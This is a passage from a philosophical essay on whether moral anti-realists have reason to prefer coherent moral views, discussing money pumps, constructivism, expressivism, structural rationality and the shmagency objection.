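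One can reply that her preferences weren't circular, because having a moderately happy child when no operation exists is a different outcome from denying the child an available operation. But the woman with the three worlds can redescribe her outcomes in the same way. She can say that choosing A over B is a different outcome from choosing A over A+. Carlsmith notes that with enough freedom of description, any series of trades maximises some consistent set of values over whole histories of the world. So we need a view about which differences between outcomes matter before we can say that someone's preferences are circular.

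### What the pump can't prove

In debates about how advanced AI systems will behave, some people have claimed more for these arguments. They have said that theorems prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse than she could have done for certain. (Expected utility is the average value a person gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.) The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they fit the pattern of maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that a person whose preferences break the conditions will lose anything.

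Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't rank a job as a nurse against a job as a violinist, and raising the nurse's pay by £100 doesn't settle the matter. She might swap the better-paid nursing job for the violinist's job, then swap that for the worse-paid nursing job, and end up £100 worse off. She can avoid this money pump, even though her preferences remain incomplete, by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

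Defenders of the money-pump argument can add the premise that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, which would make her rule irrational. Gustafsson relies on a premise of this kind. The argument is then valid, but it depends on a premise that someone willing to stick to plans will probably reject.

Another answer is that people without settled trade-offs miss chances to gain. Suppose a doctor cares about her family and her patients, and accepts only changes that harm neither. On Monday she refuses a change that would help her patients by 3 units and harm her family by 1. On Tuesday she refuses a change that would help her family by 3 units and harm her patients by 1. If she had accepted both, her family and her patients would each be better off by 2. Carlsmith finds this way of thinking useful, but warns that it treats each of a person's concerns as a small agent that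 always wants more of something. A preference for A over B may be only a readiness to choose A when those are the two options.

Carlsmith's broader complaint is that people talk as if becoming coherent required no sacrifice. Whichever of the three worlds the woman settles for, she goes against one of her preferences. She had a reason for each preference, and she may care about any of them more than about 3 units of money. She is also unlikely to meet someone who would money-pump her. Carlsmith suspects that someone who wanted more power or money would often do better to practise public speaking than to work on her views about population. The threat of a money pump therefore gives a reason to become coherent only to a person who wants what money can buy and who would lose more by keeping her circular preferences than by giving one up. Promising her more utility doesn't help, because until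 she is coherent there is no single scale on which to measure it.

Carlsmith thinks there are stronger arguments against circular preferences than the money pump. He illustrates one with gambles on pieces of fruit, but it also works with the three worlds. Suppose a die roll determines which world will exist: 1 or 2 gives A, 3 or 4 gives A+, and 5 or 6 gives B. The woman can relabel the die so that A becomes A+, A+ becomes B, and B becomes A. She will prefer the relabelled result on every roll, so it seems that she should prefer the relabelled die. Yet each world has a one-in-three chance on either die. She must either turn down a gamble that gives her a better result on every roll, or prefer one of two gambles that offer the same worlds with the same chances. Carlsmith admits that someone determined to reject principles could dismiss this argument too, but it does suggest that her preferences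 are confused, and it doesn't depend on what she would pay.

None of these arguments supports a simple or deep morality. A pluralist with ten unconnected duties can have a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, and she would lose nothing to a money pump.

### Unexplained distinctions

A person may want coherence for moral reasons, because she thinks it is unfair to judge people differently for the same act. Zhao examines an ambitious version of this idea, based on Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1991). Kagan rejects what he calls dangling distinctions, which people treat as morally important although no more general distinction explains their importance. A slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matched all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped, but this would not justify the principle. Kagan thinks the distinction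 between doing harm and allowing it is also unjustified.

If fairness required us to reject every dangling distinction, we would end up with a simple and deep theory, because each principle would need support from a more general one until only a few were left. Zhao has three replies to this argument.

- Many people see nothing wrong with unexplained distinctions between friends and strangers, or between themselves and others. A critic who insists that these need an explanation seems to want a simpler theory already, so he can't use the ban to argue for one.
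- Most people think that someone who lets another person drown is callous or cowardly, but that someone who drowns him is a monster. They may well be surer of this than of any general ban on dangling distinctions.
- Justifications have to end somewhere, as Kagan agrees. As a consequentialist, he treats the distinction between producing the most good and producing less as basic. If he can have one unexplained distinction, he needs a reason why others can't have several, and that reason is likely to be simplicity again.

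Consistency is a much weaker demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who applies the principle "don't lie" to her friends but not to strangers. She is inconsistent, but wouldn't be if her principle were "don't lie to your friends". The slaveholder can make himself consistent in the same way, by making his principles depend on skin colour. Kagan's ban rules this out, but it would also forbid most people's special concern for their friends.

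Zhao allows for a middle case, in which people sometimes give up a distinction when they see that nothing supports it, and their moralities become somewhat more unified. How unified they become depends on which distinctions people are willing to defend once they notice them. The whole argument also depends on people caring about fairness, because a charge of unfairness is no reason to change for someone whose morality has no place for fairness.

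### A taste for system

Bennett's reason for seeking general principles was personal. He wanted his attitudes to be coherent. Carlsmith quotes a similar remark by Nate Soares, who finds that he cares more about his friends than about other people, but also cares about impartiality, and is built to want to resolve such inconsistencies.

Carlsmith thinks a desire for coherence doesn't explain how philosophers treat consistency. If consistency were just one of many things they wanted, they would weigh it against the others, but in practice they treat it as a limit on which views anyone can hold. He also finds the desire "too dry and thin" as a reason for more demanding kinds of coherence. When someone has to choose between preventing suffering and having tidier values, it is hard to see why they should choose the tidier values.

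Zhao objects to imposing a taste in moral theories on other people. Moral judgements apply to everyone, and someone who thinks an act is wrong will often blame those who do it. Suppose a woman becomes a utilitarian because she likes simple theories, and then condemns people who refuse to kill one person to save five. Zhao compares her to someone who insists on seeing a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. He borrows from David Enoch the principle that people should look for an impartial solution when their preferences conflict over something that affects them all. On that principle, she shouldn't impose her preference on people who don't share it.

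An anti-realist may worry that this principle would stop her from condemning almost anything. If no morality is true, her hatred of torture is also an attitude that torturers don't share, and she has no intention of compromising with them. Her best answer is that she condemns torture for the sake of the victims, whereas the utilitarian's verdict about killing one to save five came from a preference about theories. But by giving this answer she concedes most of Zhao's point, because she treats a liking for simplicity as a poor reason to blame anyone.

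The objection has less force against a person who only wants to be consistent. If two of her ordinary judgements contradict each other and she drops one, many other people still share the one she keeps. She can also apply her taste for consistency to her own conduct, following Bennett, who said that he wanted general principles to guide him. Zhao accepts that anti-realists may make local repairs where contradictions become unwieldy, or where they no longer endorse a distinction. He denies only that they have been given good reason to throw out large parts of ordinary morality for the sake of a better theory.

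### Knowing what one is doing

Carlsmith settles on a different reason for anti-realists to do moral philosophy. He thinks it helps people see and choose what they are doing with their lives, instead of acting on whatever habits they have picked up.

Part of this is self-knowledge. A man may say that he treats all men equally while he owns male slaves. If he works out what his principle implies, he learns that he isn't the man he thought he was. Carlsmith stresses that logic doesn't yet require the man to free anyone. Carlsmith also describes friends who have given up total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, and now think ethics is "a big mess". He sympathises, but thinks they have lost something, because a total utilitarian could at least say what she was trying to bring about.

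The rest is a matter of choice, which Carlsmith illustrates with a woman eating pork chops. A friend tells her about a man who keeps a dog in a crate too small for it to turn over in, and she is horrified. She remembers that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, but feels nothing for them. She wonders whether the difference is soft fur, but the thought of a hippo in a crate upsets her too. She eventually realizes that she learned from her culture which animals to pity, and that accidents of farming, zoos and cuteness determined which ones.

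A realist would probably call this a bias. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists are too quick to say the same, since all our feelings have causes. The woman has to decide what to do now that she knows. She realises that if she had grown up among people who were cruel to dogs, she would have gone along with it. She can look at the pig again and ask what upset her about the dog. Suppose she decides it was the suffering, and puts down her fork. Carlsmith would say she cares about the pig, even if she still feels nothing, because what people care about depends partly on what they choose to do.

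This is a better reason than a taste for tidiness, because it connects coherence to something many people already want. They don't like to discover that they have spent years working for something they would have rejected if they had seen it clearly. But it is more a reason to look for incoherence than to remove it. If the woman finishes her pork chop, fully aware that her pity follows her country's customs, she may know herself as well as the woman who stops eating. This reason doesn't favour simple moralities either. Carlsmith warns against distorting or simplifying oneself to be easier to understand, and an accurate description of many people would be long and untidy.

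Carlsmith accepts that his answer, like the others, rests on something a person simply wants. This want competes with that person's other aims, including jogging, so his answer leaves open how much coherence is worth. A slaveholder could also examine his own life just as steadily and approve of it. Carlsmith expects that anti-realists can find a way to say the slaveholder has got something wrong, but he doesn't offer one, and he admits that realists can explain this more easily.

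## Whether coherence is part of having values at all

Clear guidance, self-knowledge and safety from money pumps are reasons to be coherent only for people who want those things. Some philosophers have looked for an argument that doesn't depend on what a person wants. They claim that some degree of coherence is part of having values, so nobody can have values without it.

Two commenters on the forum post *This Territory Does Not Exist* argue about a simple version of the claim that coherence is part of having values. The post itself argues that a belief is meaningless unless it affects what a person expects to experience, and therefore that it is meaningless to say the world "really exists". One commenter refuses to count a preference for something incoherent as a real value. The other objects that he is treating coherence as an objective value that everyone must have. The first replies that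 he has no preference for coherence: "It's just part of the meaning of value, that it must be coherent." When asked for evidence, he says that definitions aren't true or false, and that he expects most people, if polled, would deny that values can be incoherent and still valid.

The poll wouldn't settle much. People who gave that answer might mean that incoherent values deserve no respect, not that they don't exist. But if he is right about the meaning of the word, the ranking claim needs rewriting. Suppose Martin believes that all killing is wrong and that executions are right, and knows that an execution is a killing. On this definition he has no values about killing, so he can't have worse ones than a consistent opponent of the death penalty, just as a man without children can't be a bad father.

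### Street on ends and means

Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist, developed a more careful version in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Suppose a woman says, with full attention, that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason whatsoever to board a plane. Street thinks the woman isn't really judging that she has a reason to go to Rome, rather than making a mistake about her reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes Street's comparison: 'A "parent" who has no children is not a parent.' He finds a similar rule in her work about plain contradictions, that nobody can think both that he has a reason to do something and that he has no reason to do it.

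Both rules are narrow. Someone who forgets that Rome is overseas doesn't break the rule about means, and neither does someone who admits she has a reason to board the plane but is too frightened to do it.

Street also means more by "valuing" than wanting. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes her contrast between wanting a doughnut and feeling that a friend's loan of a car two months ago counts in favour of doing her a favour now. Valuing in this sense connects facts with responses, so it is easier to see how a person could fail to do it. If a man says that the loan counts in favour of helping his friend but that he has no reason at all to help her, we wonder what he meant by "counts in favour". But Walden complains that Street never says exactly which attitudes valuing includes, so nearly anything that shapes a person's behaviour might qualify.

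Street's theory depends on these rules. She thinks all of a person's reasons come from that person's own values. She illustrates this with two simple creatures, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. When each comes across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. To work out these reasons, Street needs a rule that takes us from ends to means. If that rule were a norm that bound every creature whatever it valued, her theory would be false, so she says the rule only describes what valuing is.

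A course handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), accepts for the sake of argument that the rule is part of the concept of valuing, but argues that Street's next inference relies on a hidden assumption. Suppose it is true by definition that the woman has, by her own lights, a reason to board the plane. Street concludes that she has a reason to board it. But if Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then by Ann's lights Bob has a reason to board a plane, and it doesn't follow that he actually has one. The inference works for the woman only if we assume that her own values settle what she has reason to do. That assumption may be true, but it is a claim about reasons, not part of the definition of valuing.

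Street's rule fits Martin only if he says that he has conclusive reason never to kill and no reason at all to avoid carrying out executions. Street can then say that he isn't really judging that all killing is wrong. More probably he thinks that there are strong reasons on both sides. Street deals with such conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply the person's own, meaning how strongly he holds it and how many of his other values are connected with it. In her example, someone wants to eat a bowl of chilli and also to live a long and healthy life, and doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, which could kill her. Her wish for a long life is deeper, so she ought not to eat the chilli. If Martin's opposition to killing shapes his politics and his friendships, and he picked up his view of executions from a newspaper, he ought by his own standards to oppose executions.

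Greif doubts that this priority for deeper values follows from what valuing is. He imagines Joe, who cares more about his health than about the pleasure of smoking. Joe starts from the pleasure anyway and concludes that he needn't live so long. Greif thinks Joe is valuing badly but still valuing something, since that is why he goes on smoking. The handout similarly argues that giving priority to a person's deepest judgements requires a view about reasons, not just about the word "valuing". So the definition may exclude the oddest combinations, but Street needs further assumptions to tell Martin which of his beliefs to give up.

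### Why expressivists need an account of consistency

Expressivists have more to explain than Street, who thinks that moral judgements can be true. In the 1960s Peter Geach, building on a point made by the logician Gottlob Frege, drew attention to moral sentences that form part of longer ones:

1. If all killing is wrong, then executions are wrong.
2. All killing is wrong.
3. So executions are wrong.

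This is a valid argument, and Martin is inconsistent because he accepts the first two lines and denies the third. An expressivist can say that line 2 expresses disapproval of killing, but a person can assert line 1 without disapproving of any killing. If "all killing is wrong" means different things in the two lines, the argument depends on an ambiguity, like an argument that uses "bank" for a riverbank in one line and a savings bank in the next. Expressivists therefore have to find a meaning that the words have in both lines, and explain why Martin is inconsistent without saying that his claims can't all be true. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

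Allan Gibbard's solution, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), treats judgements about what one ought to do as plans, including plans for situations one will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. (For judgements of moral wrongness, the plans also concern when to feel guilt and anger.) Gibbard imagines a complete plan, which either permits or rules out each option in every situation anyone could be in. He pairs each complete plan with each complete way the facts could be. The meaning of a sentence, whether it stands alone or inside a longer one, depends on which pairs it fits. Line 2 fits only pairs in which the plan rules out all killing. Line 1 excludes pairs in which the plan rules out all killing but permits executions. No pair fits both lines and also permits executions, so Martin is inconsistent.

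Gibbard can also explain what is wrong with Martin's state of mind. If Martin thinks that the state ought to execute murderers, and imagines himself as the executioner, he plans both to pull the lever and not to pull it, and he can't do both. A person whose morality gives no clear guidance could say that he doesn't want any, but that is harder to say about plans, because to plan is to settle what to do, and Martin hasn't settled what to do at the lever.

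Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, adapted Gibbard's method for constructivists. Their main example is Street's Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else. On their account, Ann ought to buy a calculator if she buys one in every possible world in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her intentions. This works well for Ann, but such definitions need some protection against inconsistency. There is no world in which Martin carries out all his intentions, so it is trivially true that he buys a calculator in every such world. It follows that he ought to buy a calculator, and ought to do everything else as well. This is the principle of explosion again, applied to plans. Schwartz and Velasco also suggest a looser definition, which ranks a person's options by, for example, how many of her strong values each one satisfies.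 On that definition, there can still be something Martin ought to do, without it following that he ought to do everything.

### Trouble with "not"

"Executions are right" may mean only that they are permissible. If that is all Martin thinks, he has no plan to execute anyone, and he can satisfy everything he believes by never killing. Yet "all killing is wrong" contradicts "executions are not wrong" just as clearly as it contradicts "the state ought to execute murderers". So the impossibility of acting on both judgements can't fully explain what is wrong with holding them.

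Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 that this is awkward for expressivists. A simple expressivist says that to think an act wrong is to disapprove of it, and then has to translate each of the following.

| What we say about Martin | What the expressivist says |
|---|---|
| He thinks that executing is wrong | He disapproves of executing |
| He doesn't think that executing is wrong | He doesn't disapprove of executing |
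| He thinks that not executing is wrong | He disapproves of not executing |
| He thinks that executing is not wrong | ? |

The word "not" can go in three places in the sentences on the left but in only two on the right. "He doesn't disapprove of executing" doesn't work for the last row, because it is also true of someone who has never thought about executions. The expressivist could add a new attitude, such as tolerance, and say that Martin tolerates executions, but then she has to explain why a person can't consistently disapprove of something and tolerate it. If she says that tolerance is simply the attitude that conflicts with disapproval, she has assumed what she set out to explain.

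Mark Schroeder, in *Being For* (2008), pointed out that expressivists usually rely on a comparison that doesn't fit. A person who intends to go out and also intends to stay in is incoherent because he has the same attitude to two things that can't both happen. But disapproval and tolerance of executions are different attitudes to the same thing. Schroeder repaired the account by giving the attitude more structure. To think an act wrong is to be for blaming people who do it, and to think it not wrong is to be for not blaming them. There are now three places for "not", and Martin is both for blaming executioners and for not blaming them, which is the same kind of conflict as between the two intentions. But when Schroeder extended this account to the rest of language, it led to consequences so hard to accept that he counted them as evidence against expressivism.

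Gibbard's complete plans avoid the gap in the table because each plan either permits or rules out any given option. He explains permitting an option as disagreeing with any plan that rules it out. Schroeder objects that disagreement between attitudes is what needs explaining. Gibbard can reply that every theory has to take something as basic, and that realists also assume that believing something conflicts with believing its denial. Nobody in this debate doubts that Martin is inconsistent. An expressivist can therefore keep removing contradictions from her morality, but until she solves this problem she can't use her theory to explain why she should.

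### Is there a reason to be rational?

Another group of philosophers studies consistency as a part of rationality in general, not only in ethics. They call its requirements structural because they govern how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever the attitudes are about. Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, lists several that John Broome proposed in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). According to Broome, a rational person doesn't believe both a claim and its denial. If she believes one claim, and believes that if it is true then so is another, she believes the other too. If she intends an end, she intends whatever she thinks is necessary for it.

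Two of these requirements apply to Martin. He believes that all killing is wrong, and that if all killing is wrong then executions are wrong, so he should believe that executions are wrong. But he already believes that executions aren't wrong, so adding this belief would make him contradict himself. He could satisfy both requirements by deciding that executions are wrong or that some killing is permissible. Lee uses a sillier example to show that the requirements don't depend on what the beliefs are about. Someone who believes that Superman is a woman, and that if Superman is a woman then it will rain tomorrow, is irrational if she doesn't believe that it will rain, even if she has strong evidence against all three claims.

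Broome asks separately whether anyone has a reason to meet these requirements. A club can require its members to wear ties without giving them a good reason to. He was inclined to think that people do have reason to be rational, but didn't think he could prove it.

Niko Kolodny thinks there is no reason to be coherent as such. In *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), he found it outlandish to count a tidy mind, alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge, as worth having for its own sake. He thought people might wrongly believe otherwise because incoherent beliefs always include one that their reasons don't support. If Martin's reasons support the claim that all killing is wrong, they count against his belief about executions, and if they support executions, they count against his belief about killing. He ought to drop whichever belief is unsupported, and doing so will make him consistent.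 On this view, his incoherence is a sign that he holds an unsupported belief, not an additional fault.

Kolodny's explanation suits moral realists better than it suits the anti-realist who began this dispute. If there are no moral facts, it is unclear what evidence Martin could have for or against executions, so it is also unclear whether either of his beliefs is less supported than the other. An anti-realist who accepts Kolodny's argument may therefore have no grounds for criticising Martin.

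Alex Worsnip defends structural rationality in *Fitting Things Together* (2021). He thinks there are two kinds of rationality, responding to reasons and being coherent, and that neither can be reduced to the other. Choices between equally good options help support this view. Mary could reasonably intend to be at the airport at seven or at the gym at seven, but something is wrong if she knowingly intends both. No reason singles out one of the intentions as the mistake. Kolodny can answer that an intention she can't carry out wastes effort. But the waste comes from having the two intentions together, so by giving this answer he already partly concedes Worsnip's point.

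Worsnip thinks that the incoherence of a combination of beliefs is a reason to leave it out when deciding what to think. When Martin next considers the death penalty, he should therefore choose only among consistent positions, which rules out his present one. This is a modest account of why coherence matters. Worsnip doesn't claim that a coherent mind is valuable in itself, or that Martin has a reason to hold one belief rather than the other. Someone who is sceptical only about morality can accept the account, but someone who doubts that there are reasons of any kind can't, because it relies on Martin having a reason to deliberate in this way.

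### A rule that nobody can break

People plainly do have inconsistent values. Someone might march against a war in the morning and cheer the news of an execution in the evening, and be sincere both times. If it were impossible to have incoherent values, nobody could be guilty of having them.

Denying that such people have values has strange results for a constructivist, as *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* shows with the example of a café customer. She judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup, though she knows she can't have both. One would expect her to have some reason to choose either. But if conflicting judgements aren't judgements, and all reasons come from judgements, she has no reason to choose either. Street can't use her rule about depth here, because the customer cares equally little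 about each.

The customer does judge that she ought to have some lunch. Under Street's rule, which covers only necessary means, this gives her a reason to have soup or salad but no reason to have soup in particular, since neither dish is necessary. The rule can't be extended to all sufficient means, because a reason to end one's hunger would then be a reason to kill oneself. The same difficulty is more serious for Martin. If his two judgements cancel each other, his belief that all killing is wrong gives him no reason to spare anybody, so he has a reason not to murder only if another of his judgements provides one.

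Lee has a reply that allows for people like Martin. He distinguishes attitudes a person is using, in thought or action, from those the person merely has in store. A man who believes that all killing is wrong still believes it while he is asleep, but he isn't using the belief. Lee argues that we can't make sense of someone using two contradictory beliefs at once, because to use a belief is to treat a question as settled, and nobody can treat the same question as settled both ways. Martin uses one of his beliefs on the march and the other in the evening. Lee adds that the requirements of coherence apply only to attitudes in use. It follows that everyone always satisfies them. On this view, the requirements describe how belief and intention work, and when we call people irrational we are criticising something else, such as a failure to respond to reasons.

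This preserves the claim that some coherence is part of having beliefs and intentions, but it does very little to support the ranking claim. On Lee's account, Martin has broken no requirement of coherence, however long he alternates between marches and cheers.

Worsnip defines incoherence in a way that allows people to be incoherent. He says a set of attitudes is incoherent if part of having them is that a person tends to give up at least one when he sees clearly that he has them all. So Martin can have inconsistent beliefs for years, as long as he doesn't consider them together. If he did consider them together, agreed that executions are killings, and still felt no pressure to change anything, he would be much harder to understand. We would start to suspect that by "killing" he meant murder, or that he was only repeating a slogan.

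One can also reply that something can fall short of the standard for its kind and still belong to that kind. Christine Korsgaard's example is a house. Part of what makes something a house is that it serves to shelter people, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but still a house. Similarly, the function of values might be to settle what to do and what to object to, and Martin's values would then be defective but still values. This fits the ranking claim better than the commenter's definition does, because there are now two moralities to compare and a standard that comes from the nature of moralities. But someone who is happy with defective values can still ask why he should want good ones.

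### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) raised that question about a whole family of theories, known as constitutivism. Constitutivists, as Paakkunainen defines them, think that the norms with authority over our actions come from what it is to be an agent. The more ambitious, including Korsgaard, hope to derive morality this way, while others hope to derive only a reason to take the means to one's ends. Enoch grants their account of agency but imagines someone who doesn't care about it. If being an agent requires meeting some standard, this person would like to be a "shmagent", something very similar to an agent but without that standard, and he asks what reason he has to be an agent instead.

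*New Shmagency Worries* explains the point with shmess, a game like chess but with slightly different rules. Anyone who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess. But when someone is deciding which game to play, the rules of chess give him no reason to choose chess.

Martin can use this argument against the commenter who defined "value". He can agree that his attitudes to killing aren't values, and call them shmalues. Because of them, he still marches against wars and cheers at executions. If the definition is correct, he has only learned something about a word. The commenter's claim that definitions aren't true or false makes this reply easier, because it lets Martin adopt another definition without making a mistake.

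A common answer to Enoch is that agency isn't a game anyone can decline to play, because asking for a reason to be an agent and weighing the answer is already acting as one. This answer has some force, but being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess may not care whether he wins. The answer also works only if the agency that nobody can escape includes the standard in dispute. To ask his question, Martin has to treat some things as reasons, but he doesn't need consistent views about executions.

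Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, allows that the question makes sense but argues that constitutivists needn't answer it, because their theory doesn't require anyone to have a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also concludes that philosophers have overrated the objection, arguing that both sides have misunderstood where the norm of agency gets its authority. A constitutivist might understandably refuse to answer. If all reasons come from agency, there are no reasons from anywhere else, and she hasn't failed by not supplying one. This is a fair defence of her theory of reasons, but it won't move Martin unless he already accepts that theory, and he might prefer to think that some of his reasons come from the suffering of the people killed.

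Martin does lose something by settling for shmalues. When he says that all killing is wrong, his friends can't infer that he will object to any particular killing, and after a while he can't infer it either. He has given up one of the main uses of a general moral claim, which is to rule things out. Pointing this out is a better reply to him than appealing to a definition, but the loss matters only if he wants to rule things out, so it is another practical reason for coherence.

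Even a complete answer to Enoch would leave most requirements of coherence unsupported. The rules that look like part of valuing or planning only forbid clear contradictions and require people to take some account of the means to their ends. Broome himself doesn't think that rationality requires all of a person's beliefs to be consistent, since nobody can see everything that follows from them. The woman with the three verdicts about worlds A, A+ and B may never notice that they form a circle, yet she values human welfare as much as anyone. The concept of valuing doesn't favour one principle over ten either, since a pluralist such as Ross clearly had values.

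## Whether the ranking commits one to moral realism

Suppose Claire thinks that no morality is objectively correct. Martin, who believes that all killing is wrong and that executions are right, tells her that he noticed the contradiction years ago and doesn't mind it. Claire answers that a coherent morality would be better. A realist who overhears them can argue that she believes in an objective value after all:

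1. Claire asserts that a coherent moral system is better than an incoherent one, other things equal.
2. Anyone who sincerely asserts this thinks it is true.
3. Claire means it to apply to everyone, whatever they happen to value. Otherwise she would have no criticism to make of Martin, who doesn't value coherence.
4. If a claim applies to everyone, whatever they happen to value, its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.
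5. So Claire thinks that at least one evaluative claim is true independently of anyone's attitudes.

Line 4 needs further argument. A speed limit applies to drivers who hate it, but it exists only because a government wanted it. A standard can apply to everyone and still come from somebody's attitudes, so the realist has to show that Claire's standard doesn't come from anyone's attitudes.

People who want to avoid the conclusion can stop the argument in several places:

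- An error theorist about all values gives up the assertion in line 1. She can go on preferring coherent moralities, but she no longer claims that they are better.
- An expressivist rejects line 2 if "true" means anything demanding, because she thinks Claire is expressing an attitude.
- Someone who recommends coherence only as a means to other things rejects line 3, since not everyone wants those things.
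- Someone who thinks that coherence is part of valuing rejects line 4. On this view, the ranking applies to everyone who has values because of what valuing is.
- The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have accepted line 5 but denied that it commits Claire to anything outside morality.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't quite establish robust moral realism, which requires a moral truth. Claire may mean that Martin would be more rational if he were coherent, which would commit her only to a truth about rationality.

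### Realism about rationality

Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about a similar case, "realism about rationality". According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in September 2018, and people still disagree about what the dispute is about.

Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which reasoning is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, but fitness has no simple one because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought that people with this mindset find it natural to see contradictory preferences as really bad, even in someone who never loses anything by having them.

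Ngo wrote his post after a conversation about morality. He had said that evolution gave people a jumble of intuitions, so it was fine for their moral preferences to contain some contradictions. A friend objected that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17) and accepting it as an axiom. Ngo replied that morality is more like taste in food. The friend then said that his preference for reasoning consistently about ethics was far stronger than his preferences about particular cases, and that a contradiction would break the thinking of a much more intelligent mind.

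The friend had made three different claims. The comparison with 51 works only if a person with a contradictory morality has got something wrong. But his strong preference for consistency is a fact about him, and his remark about larger minds is a prediction. Ngo could have accepted both without agreeing that he had any reason to remove his own contradictions. (Ngo has since moved closer to his friend. In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should treat ethics much more like physics.)

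One commenter thought Ngo was describing what philosophers call normative realism, the view that there are facts about what people have most reason to believe or do. Moral facts would be one kind of normative fact, and facts about what to believe would be another. Normative realism fits the idea that contradictions are bad whatever their consequences, but not everything on Ngo's list. An exact theory of gliding doesn't give anyone a reason to glide, and there could likewise be a simple and exact theory of how successful agents think without anyone having a reason to think that way.

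In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), a discussion of normative realism, Ben Garfinkel noted that many people in his community call themselves anti-realists but treat some ways of thinking as incorrect, not just different from their own. Many of them, for example, are Bayesians, who think that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. A man who is 70% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't breaks these laws, because the two figures should add up to 100%. But if there are no facts about what anyone should think, it isn't true that he should think anything else. Garfinkel compared anti-realists who argue about the correct theory of rational choice to an atheist who follows debates about which god is the true one.

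He also criticised writers who deny that there is anything people should do and then conclude that people should just do what they want. He pointed out that this follows no better than the conclusion that they should all open souvenir shops. Claire would be making the same mistake if she argued that, since no morality is correct, people should at least have a coherent one. The absence of moral truth doesn't support the ranking claim, so she needs another basis for it.

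In the comments on *Realism and Rationality*, Wei Dai doubted that many people deny every kind of normative fact. He more often met people who were realists about rationality but not about morality. Claire could take this position and say that Martin is irrational, whatever he values, but that no act is right or wrong. Garfinkel replied that nearly all the standard arguments against moral facts apply to facts about rationality too. If it is mysterious how an act could be wrong, or how anyone could detect that it is, it is just as mysterious how a combination of attitudes could be one that nobody should have.

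### Do reasons for belief and moral reasons stand or fall together?

In *The Normative Web*, Terence Cuneo (2007) argues for moral realism by comparing moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about reasons for belief. An example of an epistemic fact is that it is unreasonable to believe something against overwhelming evidence.

1. There are epistemic facts only if there are moral facts.
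2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are any moral facts, moral realism is correct.
5. So moral realism is correct.

Cuneo supports the first premise by comparing the two kinds of fact. James Lenman's review of *The Normative Web* lists six features that make anti-realists suspicious of moral facts and that Cuneo also finds in epistemic ones. For example, both kinds of fact are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, seem to explain little else, and seem to have authority over people regardless of what those people want. Lenman illustrates the last feature by adapting one of Cuneo's examples, in which a man aims always to believe the worst of someone he knows. When he sees her rescue children from a fire, he can't help believing that she is brave. He is justified in believing this, even though the belief defeats his goal.

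It is less obvious that people disagree as much about epistemic facts as about moral ones. They often disagree about abortion but usually agree about what counts as evidence of rain. Cuneo replies that moral disagreements involve disagreements about what it is reasonable to believe, for instance about religion and human nature.

In defence of the second premise, Cuneo argues that it is self-defeating to recommend the view that there are no epistemic facts. If nobody has a reason to believe anything, nobody has a reason to believe that view. Garfinkel thinks anti-realism undermines itself similarly, but he quotes Derek Parfit's admission that this may not refute it. A view can be true even if nobody could have a reason to hold it. The commenter who connected Ngo's post with normative realism also saw that a convinced anti-realist needn't worry, because she can justify her beliefs by her own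 standards and ignore the realist's. He thought the argument should influence undecided people more, since they have the concept of a reason and only wonder whether it applies to anything.

Most critics attack the first premise, and some think that reasons for belief are much less mysterious than moral reasons. Heathwood (2009) argues this in *Moral and Epistemic Open-Question Arguments*, using a test from G. E. Moore. Someone can know that an act would produce the most pleasure and still sensibly ask whether it would be good, which suggests that being good isn't the same as producing the most pleasure. Heathwood finds this test convincing for morality but not for belief. If a man knows that the evidence makes astrology almost certainly false, it is hard to see what more he could be asking if he asks whether it is reasonable to think it false. So the fact that this is reasonable may be an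 ordinary descriptive fact. *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* answers Heathwood on behalf of realists who want to keep both Moore's test and Cuneo's argument.

Lenman makes a similar suggestion in terms of probability. When people say that A is a reason to believe B, they may often mean only that A makes B more likely, given what else they know:

P(B | A and background evidence) > P(B | background evidence)

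Suppose the chance of a fire in the hills is 1% on an ordinary day and 60% on a day when there is smoke. Smoke is then evidence of fire, and would be even if nobody cared about fires. In the same way, what the man with the corrupt goal saw makes it likely that the woman is brave, whatever his goal is.

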